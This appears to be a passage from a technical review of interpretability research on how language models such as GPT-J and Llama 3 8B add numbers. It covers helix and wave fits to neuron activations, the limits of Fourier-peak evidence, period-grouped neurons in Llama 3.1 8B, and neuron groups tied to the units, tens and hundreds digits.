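where $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, and $T$ for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each wave has a strength $c_{T,t}$ and a phase $d_{T,t}$, the number at which it peaks. That makes 27 parameters for a neuron's preactivations on 10,000 sums.

The formula follows from the helix because a preactivation is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. If the state consists of helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, any such sum combines linear terms, sines and cosines in those three quantities, and a sine and a cosine of the same period add up to one shifted wave. The fit therefore mainly tests whether the helices contain the parts of the state that determine these neurons' preactivations.

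Each term makes a distinct pattern on an activation map. A wave in $a$ gives horizontal bands, and a wave in $a+b$ gives diagonal ones. A period of 10 makes thin lines, while a period of 100 makes a broad stripe that repeats 100 later. The nonlinear function suppresses most of the low parts of the wave and leaves the crests, and the crest of a long wave looks much like a range. Neuron 9208 in Llama 3 8B may be an example. Its three labels suggest a main peak and weaker ones about 100 away, which a wave of period 100 plus a slower change in strength would produce without any categories.

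Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how much the formula captures by replacing the preactivations of the top neurons with the fitted values. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real preactivations of the same neurons. The fit was generally better for the more important neurons. Waves in $a$ and $b$ dominated in MLPs 14 to 18, and waves in $a+b$ dominated in later MLPs, which agrees with the boundary at layer 19.

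The 75% would be easier to judge against a matching test of the types, but Nikankin and colleagues don't report one. In such a test, each neuron would be fully active for the sums that fit its template and inactive for all others. Switching neurons off shows that the model needs them, while replacing their activations with the values a description predicts shows how much of their relevant behaviour the description captures. The wave description has therefore passed a harder test than the types, although it lost a quarter of the performance.

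However, the four periods can't describe every neuron in the catalogue. Neuron 9988 in Llama 3 8B, the one for multiples of 13, would need a wave of period 13. The formula could include more periods, but it would lose some of its appeal, which is that it explains everything with a few fixed waves.

The waves also help to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers to sums, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the strongest wave in the final logits usually has a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. The logits also generally fall as the numbers get larger, which favours the lower of the two. Failing to carry could also make an answer ten too low, but these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as that explanation would predict. Nikankin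 and colleagues attributed Llama 3 8B's errors to weak promotion of the right answer. The wave explanation is more specific because it predicts which wrong answer the model will give.

### A peak in the spectrum is not enough

Much of this research begins by finding peaks in a Fourier spectrum. *Convergent Evolution*, whose authors include all four from the GPT-2 study, warns that a peak at period 10 doesn't mean a model can tell last digits apart.

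The argument starts from what a peak measures. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, for $N$ numbers in all, and sort the numbers into classes by their remainder after division by $T$. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total strength of the wave of period $T$ and its overtones (such as 5 and 2 for a period of 10). Then

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average embedding of class $r$ and $\mu$ is the average of all embeddings. A peak therefore means that the class averages are far apart. It gives no information about how widely the members of each class are scattered around their average.

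The paper's theorem has two parts. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class averages coincide and no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance. And however large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings for which the best linear probe is still barely better than chance. In short, a peak is necessary but not sufficient. (The first part strictly holds only for probes that rely on differences between averages. If the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are -1, 0, 1 and 0, there is no wave of period 2, but a cut at -0.5 still sorts three of the four numbers correctly into even and odd.)

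The second part rests on a simple construction. Write each number as $n=r+mT$, where $r$ is its remainder, and give it a one-dimensional embedding:

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm$$

With $T=10$, $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the rest of the number, so 158 has $r=8$ and $m=15$. For the numbers from 0 to 999, with $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, numbers ending in 8 get values between 40 and 43, and numbers ending in 9 get values starting at 45. The ten last digits form separate groups, so a linear probe can identify every one.

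If $B=50$, then 157, 158, 159 and 160 lie at 785, 790, 795 and 800. All the numbers are now in their usual order, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut a line into at most ten pieces, each with a single label. When a run of ten numbers lies within one piece, that label is right for one of them. The nine cuts can add at most nine more correct answers, so the best possible accuracy is 109 out of 1,000, or 10.9%, compared with 10% by chance.

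The peak is exactly the same in both cases. Changing $B$ moves all the class averages by the same amount, so the distances between them depend only on $A$. (The paper illustrates the second case with $B=31$. The proof needs a value above 45, so that each block of ten numbers ends before the next begins.)

This happens in real networks too. The researchers trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens of text, including a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. They scored linear probes on the number embeddings from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The transformer scored 96 for telling odd numbers from even ones and 85 for identifying the last digit. The LSTM scored at chance on both, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Its embeddings varied so much between numbers with the same last digit that this variation hid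 the differences between digits. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to the state instead of overwriting it, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 for odd and even and 39 for the last digit.

Even without a model, a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has peaks at the same periods. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping only these overall frequencies, the transformer still developed the peaks, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

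The paper names the studies by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues as examples of inferring too much from spectra. This is fair for some of their evidence, such as the waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test by filtering, but less fair for their main results, because both groups also removed particular waves and measured the damage. The warning applies even less to the helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark tested by patching. They had their own reason to be careful with spectra, since GPT-J's peak at period 2 appears when they analyse 360 numbers but not 361.

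Large pre-trained models also pass the probe test for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. GPT-2 XL scores at least 98 on each, and Llama 3 8B scores 100. Llama 3 8B also scores 99.8 for division by 3, but only 54.5 for 8, 10.5 for 9 and below chance for 7. These low scores raise a question about the modulo type, because Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue includes remainders for all of these divisors. The probes test only the embeddings, so later layers may compute the missing remainders from other information. If they don't, some of the labels for 7 and 9 may describe their neurons only loosely, which the matching threshold allows.

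### One algorithm or many rules

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but call the findings of Zhou and colleagues "only a partial view", because many other features, and heuristics that rely on the waves, also take part in the calculation. They also object that the GPT-2 results come from a model specially trained on addition, and they doubt that we can learn much about large networks or other operators from algorithms in tiny networks. On their account, neurons use waves to implement many unrelated rules.

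A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark drew the opposite conclusion. They count Nikankin and colleagues among those who find heuristics instead of a definite algorithm, and they present the Clock as evidence that models learn "complex mathematical algorithms" from ordinary text. The first objection doesn't apply to them, since they tested general models without extra training. The objection about other operators still applies, given how the helix performed on division and multiplication.

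The algorithm also has a gap at its centre. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helices for $a$ and $b$ go into MLPs 14 to 18 and that a helix for $a+b$ comes out, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines them. They suspect trigonometric identities like those in the one-layer model. Neurons could do this in various ways. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 59 and found preactivations that almost perfectly match one wave in each operand, $\cos x+\cos y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two angles with their phases. If the nonlinear function were a square, the result would contain

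$$2\cos x\cos y=\cos(x+y)+\cos(x-y)$$

The first term is the wave in $a+b$ that the model needs. The second is a wave in $a-b$, which neurons with other phases would have to cancel. The neurons in such a group add two numbers only collectively.

Without the missing step, it is hard to say which algorithm GPT-J uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the $a+b$ helix as compelling evidence for the Clock in all three models, but the Pizza algorithm also produces a circle for $a+b$, though one that shrinks when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues told the two algorithms apart by checking whether the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$. The same check could be done in GPT-J, one period at a time, but Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report one. They do mention the Pizza algorithm as a reason to think the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

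In Llama 3.1 8B, the first operand fits a helix about as well as in GPT-J, but the a+b helix explains less of the state at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs allow other methods. They also note that some of the Llama 3 8B neurons published by Nikankin and colleagues look unlike any they saw in GPT-J, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. Each description is therefore best supported in the model its proponents studied most closely. But Nikankin and colleagues also repeated their experiments on GPT-J, where switching off matching neurons again reduced accuracy, so both descriptions have some support in that model.

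*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, builds on the algorithmic reading. It describes the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B as "a truly general and reliable algorithm" and argues that its discovery supports trusting the model with unseen sums, as long as the circuit controls the output. It cites both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark for the finding that large models represent numbers on several circles, although Nikankin and colleagues concluded that there was no such algorithm. GPT-J's neurons can't establish that Llama 3.1 8B uses one. The evidence for that comes largely from later work by Feucht and colleagues, who found neurons with specific periods in Llama itself.

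## Llama 3.1 8B: 28 neurons grouped by period

Feucht and colleagues started with calendar questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that Llama 3.1 8B answers this one by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then turning 14 into February. The model might instead have started at August and gone halfway round a circle of twelve, because *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had shown that Llama and Mistral models place the months and the days of the week on circles.

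Tracing addition in Llama 3.1 8B revealed 28 neurons in one layer that fire at regular intervals and write to circles with the same periods. This study links single neurons to the wave description more directly than any other. It also shows where Llama combines two numbers into a sum, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J.

### Six months after August

The study used four tasks: months, weekdays, 24-hour time, and plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't simply rotate along a circle, because then "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year. For offsets of up to 12 months, the published accuracies imply that it answered only about two thirds of the questions that pass December correctly.

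To find where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that learns which part of the state to copy. It replaces only the component in a small subspace, here of 8 to 16 directions out of 4,096:

$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{h}_o+R\,(R^{\top}\mathbf{h}_c-R^{\top}\mathbf{h}_o)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_o$ is the state in the original prompt, $\mathbf{h}_c$ is the state in another prompt, and the columns of $R$ are the directions. Training changes $R$ but not the model. For example, to find the directions that carry the offset, one could copy from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and train $R$ until the model answers October, which is six months after April. The researchers learned separate subspaces for the starting point, the offset and the answer, using 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task, and tested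 them on 512 others.

Patching the starting point or the offset at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, gave the intended answer in 93 to 99% of tests on the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, patching could no longer cleanly change either input, but patching the answer worked in 85% of tests for months, 94% for hours and 98% for weekdays. The MLP seems to do much of the work of combining the two inputs. For plain sums, patching the answer after the MLP worked in 97% of tests, but patching either operand before it worked in only 62 to 64%, perhaps because the model has already started to mix them.

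The next experiment shows that the answer at this point is a number. Patching the answer from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make the model output 14 or 114. Across all month questions, the model output the expected total, or that total plus 100, over 60% of the time, and it never output a month. It also distinguished totals of 9 and 21, although both lead to September. Patching in reverse, from "6+8=" into a month question, produced February, and such patches worked about as often as the unpatched model answers month questions correctly.

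When Llama got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into a sum still revealed the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases. This means Llama often adds correctly and then fails to convert the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the conversion works, but they found that the circle for the answer appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. That circle may not be continuous, since Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states.

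The model doesn't seem to have a standard number for each weekday. The researchers had to count Monday as 5 to make sense of the patching results, but in a later steering experiment they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They chose each numbering because it fitted the results, so the weekday task is weaker evidence that the model computes particular sums.

### Choosing neurons by where they write

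Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the answer. For each neuron, they measured how much of its output vector $\mathbf{v}_n$ lies in the learned answer subspace:

$$\omega_n=\frac{\lVert R^{\top}\mathbf{v}_n\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_n\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the vector lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The researchers kept neurons scoring above 0.4 for addition, a cut-off they chose by eye from the distribution of scores. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. A random vector would score about 0.06 against a 16-dimensional subspace, so 0.4 is far above chance. But a neuron can pass with only 16% of its vector's squared length inside the subspace, and the rest of the vector may have other effects.

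The same cut-off gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All were among the 28 except one hours neuron, which was ignored.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared this selection with one that used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the model's prediction. The 40 neurons with the largest average effect in layer 18 included 14 of the 15 for weekdays but only 17 of the 28 for addition. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on the original study, so the team was not entirely independent.

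Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons by zeroing them, by reversing the sign of their activations, and by zeroing all the other neurons in the layer 18 MLP. The table gives the share of correct answers, with calendar and clock offsets limited to one cycle.

| Task | Full model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
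| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

Zeroing the 28 neurons shows that the model needs them, and keeping only them shows that it can mostly work without the other 14,000 or so neurons in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), who were not part of the original team, zeroed the same neurons in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and saw addition accuracy fall from 94.3% to 23.6%.

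However, these 28 neurons are only part of the adding mechanism. Attention and all the other MLPs worked normally in these tests. The model also solved 24% of the sums without the 28, far above chance, so other neurons must contribute. By contrast, zeroing Du and colleagues' 320 neurons, spread over 16 layers of the closely related Llama 3 8B, left almost no correct sums.

When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons, most of the additional errors were in sums of large numbers. They think their cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

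### The same period for firing and writing

To see when the neurons fire, Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same total. The averages rise and fall at regular intervals, and the neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The patterns carry over between tasks. For example, neuron 8409, which has a period of 10, responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00".

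The researchers trained linear probes on plain sums to see where the neurons write, using two probes for every period from 1 to 150. One probe reads the sine of the sum from the model's state and the other reads the cosine. Their directions define a plane in which the sums lie on a circle. Each neuron's output vector aligned best with the plane for the period at which the neuron fires, so a neuron that fires every 5 numbers aligned best with the plane for period 5.

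The selection rule didn't guarantee this result, because it required the neurons to write to the answer subspace but didn't use their activations. They could have fired for ranges or for arbitrary sets of sums. Output vectors from different groups are at right angles, so writing to one circle leaves the others unchanged. Clustering the neurons by their output vectors alone produces the same groups as sorting them by when they fire.

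The probes recover periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 well, but the signal for longer periods is spread over many neighbouring ones. Feucht and colleagues chose 50 and 100 from the longer periods, partly because earlier work had used them and they fit a base-10 number system.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the company behind the study, illustrates this with 6 + 8. The three shortest periods show that the answer is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 and ends in 4. The longer periods then distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

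The six periods may also explain the odd answer of 114. Because 100 is a multiple of all six, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The paper's explanation is that calendar questions never require the hundreds, because their totals are small. But about half of the plain sums have totals above 100, and the model solved 86% of all the sums with only the 28 neurons left in the layer. If those neurons carried only the six waves, another part of the model would have to determine whether to add the hundred.

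Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the periods depend on using neurons as the unit by studying three transcoders for the same layer. A transcoder approximates an MLP with a larger set of learned units, only a few of which are active at once. They selected units using the same score and cut-off as for the neurons, which gave 48 to 87 units per transcoder. These units covered the same periods, and most closely matched one of the 28 neurons.

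In the transcoder with 87 such units, removing all their contributions lowered addition accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that were closest to neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing both sets therefore did more damage than removing the 63 alone, which suggests that each set can partly replace the other. This is hard to reconcile with Shabalin and Piotrowski's view that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training.

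### The period-5 group and the two parity neurons

Six of the 28 neurons have a period of 5. In the plane for that period, each neuron's output vector is an arrow with a fixed direction. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses it. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and so is at 144° on the circle. The sum of the six arrows points roughly there, though no single arrow has to. As the starting hour changes, the sum rotates with the correct answer.

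A single neuron can't move the state to every point on a circle, because it can only move it back and forth along one line. That takes at least two neurons with different directions, and in practice more, because each neuron's response also contains unwanted parts that others have to cancel. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for small networks that do modular addition. If every unit sums two waves, one for each operand, with random phases, and cuts off negative values, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Llama's neurons use a different nonlinear function, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

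A period of 2 is simpler. Even and odd are just two opposite points, so one line is enough. Two neurons write along almost exactly the same line (their output vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.997 within the answer subspace):

- Neuron 10297 fires when one number is even and the other is odd, so that the total is odd.
- Neuron 1712 fires when both numbers are even. Its activation is always negative, so it pushes the state in the opposite direction from neuron 10297.

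Neither description covers the sum of two odd numbers, which is also even. The model might treat a sum as even when neuron 10297 is inactive, but Feucht and colleagues don't discuss this case.

To test what the pair contributes, they zeroed just these two neurons in the months task, and probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity. For a total of 14, that would mean from February towards January and March. The circle of period 2 therefore helps to separate neighbours such as 13 and 14, which are very close on the circle of period 100.

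### Why multiplication helps

With $\mathbf{g}_n$ and $\mathbf{u}_n$ for its two sets of input weights, the gated activation of a Llama neuron is

$$z_n=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_n\cdot\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{u}_n\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

Feucht and colleagues call the two factors the gate activation and the up activation. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero.

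Plotting each neuron's gate and up activations separately revealed two patterns. In a split neuron, one activation responds mainly to the starting point and the other mainly to the offset. For example, the gate of neuron 8887, from the period-5 group, activates when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and its up activation is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, as with six or eleven hours. In a mixed neuron, such as 8409, both activations respond to both inputs.

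The authors suggest that split neurons use the multiplication to combine the two inputs. Multiplying two waves again gives a useful wave in the sum and an unwanted one in the difference, which illustrates how this could work, though the authors didn't fit this identity to the neurons:

$$\cos x\cos y=\tfrac12\left[\cos(x+y)+\cos(x-y)\right]$$

For an idealised version of neuron 8887, let $a$ be the starting hour and $b$ the offset, with $x=2\pi a/5$ and $y=2\pi(b-1)/5$. Then $\cos(x+y)$ peaks whenever dividing $a+b$ by 5 leaves a remainder of 1.

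The unwanted wave still makes the product vary when the sum is the same. The product is 1 for six hours after 15:00, 0.65 for four hours after 17:00 and 0.10 for five hours after 16:00, although the answer is 21:00 each time. If another neuron computes $\sin x\sin y$ and writes with the opposite sign, the two contributions add up to $\cos(x+y)$, which is 1 in all three cases. Two real neurons would not be enough, because SiLU suppresses the product whenever the gate is strongly negative.

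*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports such products in a very different network, which generates an image of the sum from images of two numbers. In that network, attention supplies a separate factor for each number, and the products appear in the feed-forward layer.

Feucht and colleagues used a less specific measure in Llama. They compared each neuron's gate and up weights with the learned subspaces for the starting point and the offset. They counted a neuron as split if, for both sets of weights, one overlap was at least 50% larger than the other. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons met this condition. As written, the rule doesn't require the gate and up weights to favour different inputs, so a neuron would also count if both favoured the starting hour.

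For plain addition, all 28 neurons are mixed. The simplest account, in which each factor depends on one number, therefore fits the clock task better than "6+8=". Multiplication could still combine the two numbers in mixed neurons. If each factor contains a wave in each number, multiplying the factors gives the required cross terms, along with terms in a single number that other neurons would have to cancel. Nobody has yet shown that the 28 neurons cancel these terms.

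### Steering the total

To test whether the circles affect the model's answers, Feucht and colleagues tried to change the total that the model uses. On the other tasks, they used the probes trained on plain sums to move the state after layer 18 to a chosen number's position on several circles at once. For "What is four months after March?", the total is 7, so changing it to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

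Averaged over prompts, the model shifted towards the intended answers in all four tasks. Since the probes were not trained on months or weekdays, this is good evidence that the tasks share the same number circles. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the results still varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Goodfire concedes that having to intervene so strongly leaves the account "compelling, but incomplete". Later layers may use other information about the total that the steering doesn't change.

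Feucht and colleagues examined neurons only in layer 18 of one model, and only on questions that count forwards, not ones like "four months before July". Some of the computation probably happens in other layers. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts, mostly ordinary web text, for neurons that repeatedly matter together, without specifying a task. One group they found has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 and supports addition. When they removed it, the model's continuation of "43 active cases (40 at the border and" changed from "three" to "four".

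## Llama 3 8B: separate groups for units, tens and hundreds

Waves with periods of 10 and 100 match the way people write numbers, which suggests that we could also sort neurons by whether they help produce the units, tens or hundreds digit of the answer. Llama 3 8B treats 158 as a single token, so any specialisation by digit in its neurons must come from training.

### Errors in one digit at a time

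Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make when adding several numbers. For 132+238+324+139, which equals 833, typical wrong answers are 633 and 823 rather than 831 or 834. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one incorrect digit. GPT-4o also tended to be off by multiples of 10 on sums of 15 numbers.

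In another test, Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% for tens and 92% for hundreds. If it compared the numbers by overall size, 121 and 821 should be easier to tell apart than 121 and 122, yet it did slightly worse on hundreds than on units.

Levy and Geva infer that the model represents numbers in fragments, perhaps digit by digit. The addition errors are weak evidence for this, because other mechanisms would produce them too. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark attributed GPT-J's errors of ten to a wave of period 10, and a carrying mistake usually makes just one digit wrong.

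### Reading a digit and changing it

Levy and Geva looked for digits inside the model by training a circular probe for each digit position. Each probe reads a point on a circle, like the sine and cosine probes of Feucht and colleagues, but this circle has only ten points, one for each value of the digit. For 158, the three probes should give angles of 36°, 180° and 288°. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all layers from layer 3 on, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. In the best layer, the figures were 96% and 100%.

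The same method with digits in base 9 or 11 recovered only 7 to 12% of the numbers, so base 10 is special. Base 5 was in between, at 67% and 72%. Reading the whole number from a single circle worked less than 1% of the time. This comparison is uneven because a probe for one decimal digit can be off by up to 18° and still round to the right digit, while a circle of 2,000 numbers allows an error of only 0.09°.

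The probes also can't distinguish ten separate tens digits from a smooth wave of period 100. On a circle with that period, the numbers from 50 to 59 occupy one tenth of the circumference. A probe can rotate the circle so that the middle of this arc lies at the position for 5. Every number then rounds to its correct tens digit.

Levy and Geva next tried to change a digit by reversing both of its coordinates, which moves it half a turn around the circle and so adds 5 modulo 10. For example, doing this to the tens digit of 375 in "375+0=" should make the model answer 325. They did this in layer 3 of Llama 3 8B for all numbers from 0 to 999. The model gave exactly the intended answer for 15% of hundreds digits, 10% of tens digits and 15% of units digits, compared with less than 1% for a method that shifts the number's value along a line. About half of the answers were "close", which seems to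 allow an error of one in the changed digit.

These rates show that the circles affect the answer, but not that they are the model's main representation of the number. The researchers had to multiply the reversed coordinates by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other, redundant ways.

### Scoring neurons by digit position

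Levy and Geva studied the model's state, whereas in *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a single digit position. They used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, each preceded by one solved example. No problem involved a carry, so each digit of the answer depended on just one pair of digits.

For each neuron and position, they sorted the prompts into classes by the pair of digits at that position. They then calculated a Fisher score, which compares how much the neuron's activation varies between classes and within them:

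$$F=\frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts in class $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the activation in that class, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. Suppose a neuron has these activations:

| Prompt | Units pair | Hundreds pair | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157+431 | 7+1 | 1+4 | 5 |
| 237+361 | 7+1 | 2+3 | 6 |
| 154+432 | 4+2 | 1+4 | 1 |
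| 234+362 | 4+2 | 2+3 | 2 |

The overall mean is 3.5. For the units, the class means are 5.5 and 1.5. Each prompt's class mean is 2 away from the overall mean, so the numerator is 4 × 2² = 16. Each activation is 0.5 away from its class mean, so the denominator is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the score is 16. For the hundreds, the class means are 3 and 4, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 16, so the score is 1/16. This neuron would belong to the units group and not to the hundreds group.

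The researchers tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 0.6 worked best for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds. (A footnote in the paper swaps the values for units and tens.) A score of $F$ means that the digit pair accounts for $F/(1+F)$ of the neuron's variation, so at a threshold of 0.6, a units neuron can qualify when the pair accounts for 37.5% of its variation.

These low thresholds make the groups very large. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belong to one of them. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% per layer for high faithfulness, and Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that accounted for most of one layer's contribution. The Fisher score doesn't test whether the answer depends on a neuron, so many neurons in the groups may contribute little.

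At thresholds of 0.7 or more, fewer than 2% of the neurons belong to more than one group. This is largely a consequence of the scoring, though the paper presents it as a first sign that the model handles the digits separately. If a neuron scores 0.7 for one position, that position explains at least 41% of the neuron's variation. The digits at different positions vary more or less independently in these prompts, so a neuron can belong to two groups only if the two positions together explain at least 82% of its variation.

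### Swapping one digit of the answer

The causal test is more convincing because it patches the activations of a whole group at once. For example, the researchers patched a group's activations from 123+562=685 into 123+456=579. If the groups are independent, swapping the units group should give 575, the tens group 589, and the hundreds group 679. They did this at the last token in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, and in corresponding layers of two other models that read numbers whole.

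The table shows the increase in the intended answer's probability, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the share of 200 pairs in which the model switched to that answer.

| Model | Operator | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 30.9 (51%) | 22.8 (33%) | 45.6 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 28.5 (49%) | 14.4 (19.5%) | 36.3 (51%) |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 23.2 (24%) | 17.7 (15%) | 29.7 (33.5%) |
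| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.8 (20.5%) | 11.3 (7.5%) | 15.9 (10.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 27.8 (44%) | 42.6 (54%) | 37.4 (51.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 50.3 (64%) | 44.7 (53%) | 45.3 (54.5%) |

These results are for pairs that differ in the second operand, but pairs that differ in the first gave similar results. The figures are probably slightly optimistic because the researchers report the best threshold for each group.

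Of the eight ways to combine the digits of the two results, the intended combination gained the most in every test. This is good evidence that the groups affect different digits, but the paper's claim that the other digits remain "largely unaffected" is too strong. When the researchers swapped the units group for addition in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 78.9 points. The intended answer gained 30.9 and the other six combinations gained 18.2 in total, including 10.6 for the answer with both the tens and the units from the second sum. The remaining 30 points must have gone to answers outside the eight combinations, which have at least one digit that came from neither result. For the other swaps in Llama 3 8B, between 23 and 29 points went to such answers.

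Du and colleagues changed the units digit in 81.4% of cases with far fewer neurons, although their criterion seems to have been looser. The large groups may therefore include many neurons that disturb the answer without helping to set the chosen digit.

The paper also reports that addition and subtraction use mostly different neurons, with an average overlap of 9 to 20% among the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each position. Nikankin and colleagues, by contrast, found that the two operators share about 70% of their important neurons. Some of the low overlap looks like an artefact. In layer 16, the tens groups share exactly four neurons whether the cutoff is the top 50 or the top 1,000. Two random lists of 1,000 would share about 70, so at least one of the lists probably has fewer than 1,000 neurons.

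### What happens to the carry

Carries are a problem for independent digit groups, because a sum of 12 in the units also changes the tens. To see whether the units group controls the carry, the researchers ran the model on 347+231=578 and swapped in the units group from 347+415=762. The answer should be 582 if the group controls the carry and 572 if it doesn't. Over 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry gained much more probability than the answer with it. The same happened when they swapped in a tens group from a sum that carries into the hundreds.

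They conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. But they selected the groups using only problems without carries, so the groups could not have included neurons that respond only when there is a carry.

Two other studies looked for the carry in the model's state. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes detected carries at all three positions almost perfectly by layer 19, where they could also reliably predict the sum. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 347+415, the units add up to 12, which would correspond to 1.2 and give a carry of 1. On this account, a little noise could push a value of 0.9 past 1 and produce the wrong carry.

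### Which neuron types fit a digit position

To compare their groups with the heuristic types, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each position in each of layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. They plotted each neuron's average activation for every pair of digits. Their published examples include:

- **Units group:** neuron 136 in layer 19 responds to even results, neuron 2862 in layer 21 to results ending in 6, and neuron 425 in layer 15 to second operands ending in 2.
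- **Tens group:** neuron 232 in layer 17 responds to first operands with a tens digit of 0.
- **Hundreds group:** neuron 2705 in layer 23 responds to results from 900 to 999.

The researchers suggest that heuristic neurons may be "single-neuron approximations of low-level arithmetic subroutines", each belonging to one digit position. On this view, the types and the digit groups describe the same mechanism at different scales. They call their results preliminary and don't report how many of the neurons had a clear pattern. They chose neurons that depend strongly on one digit position, so the match between pattern and position is partly a result of the selection method.

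Some of the types fit this idea. Patterns that fix one digit, such as ..6, fit by definition. Remainders after division by 2 or 5 also fit, because the last digit determines them. *Convergent Evolution* supports a link between remainders and the number system. It trained models on six-digit addition in base 15 instead of base 10, and the remainders that probes could read perfectly were then those for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

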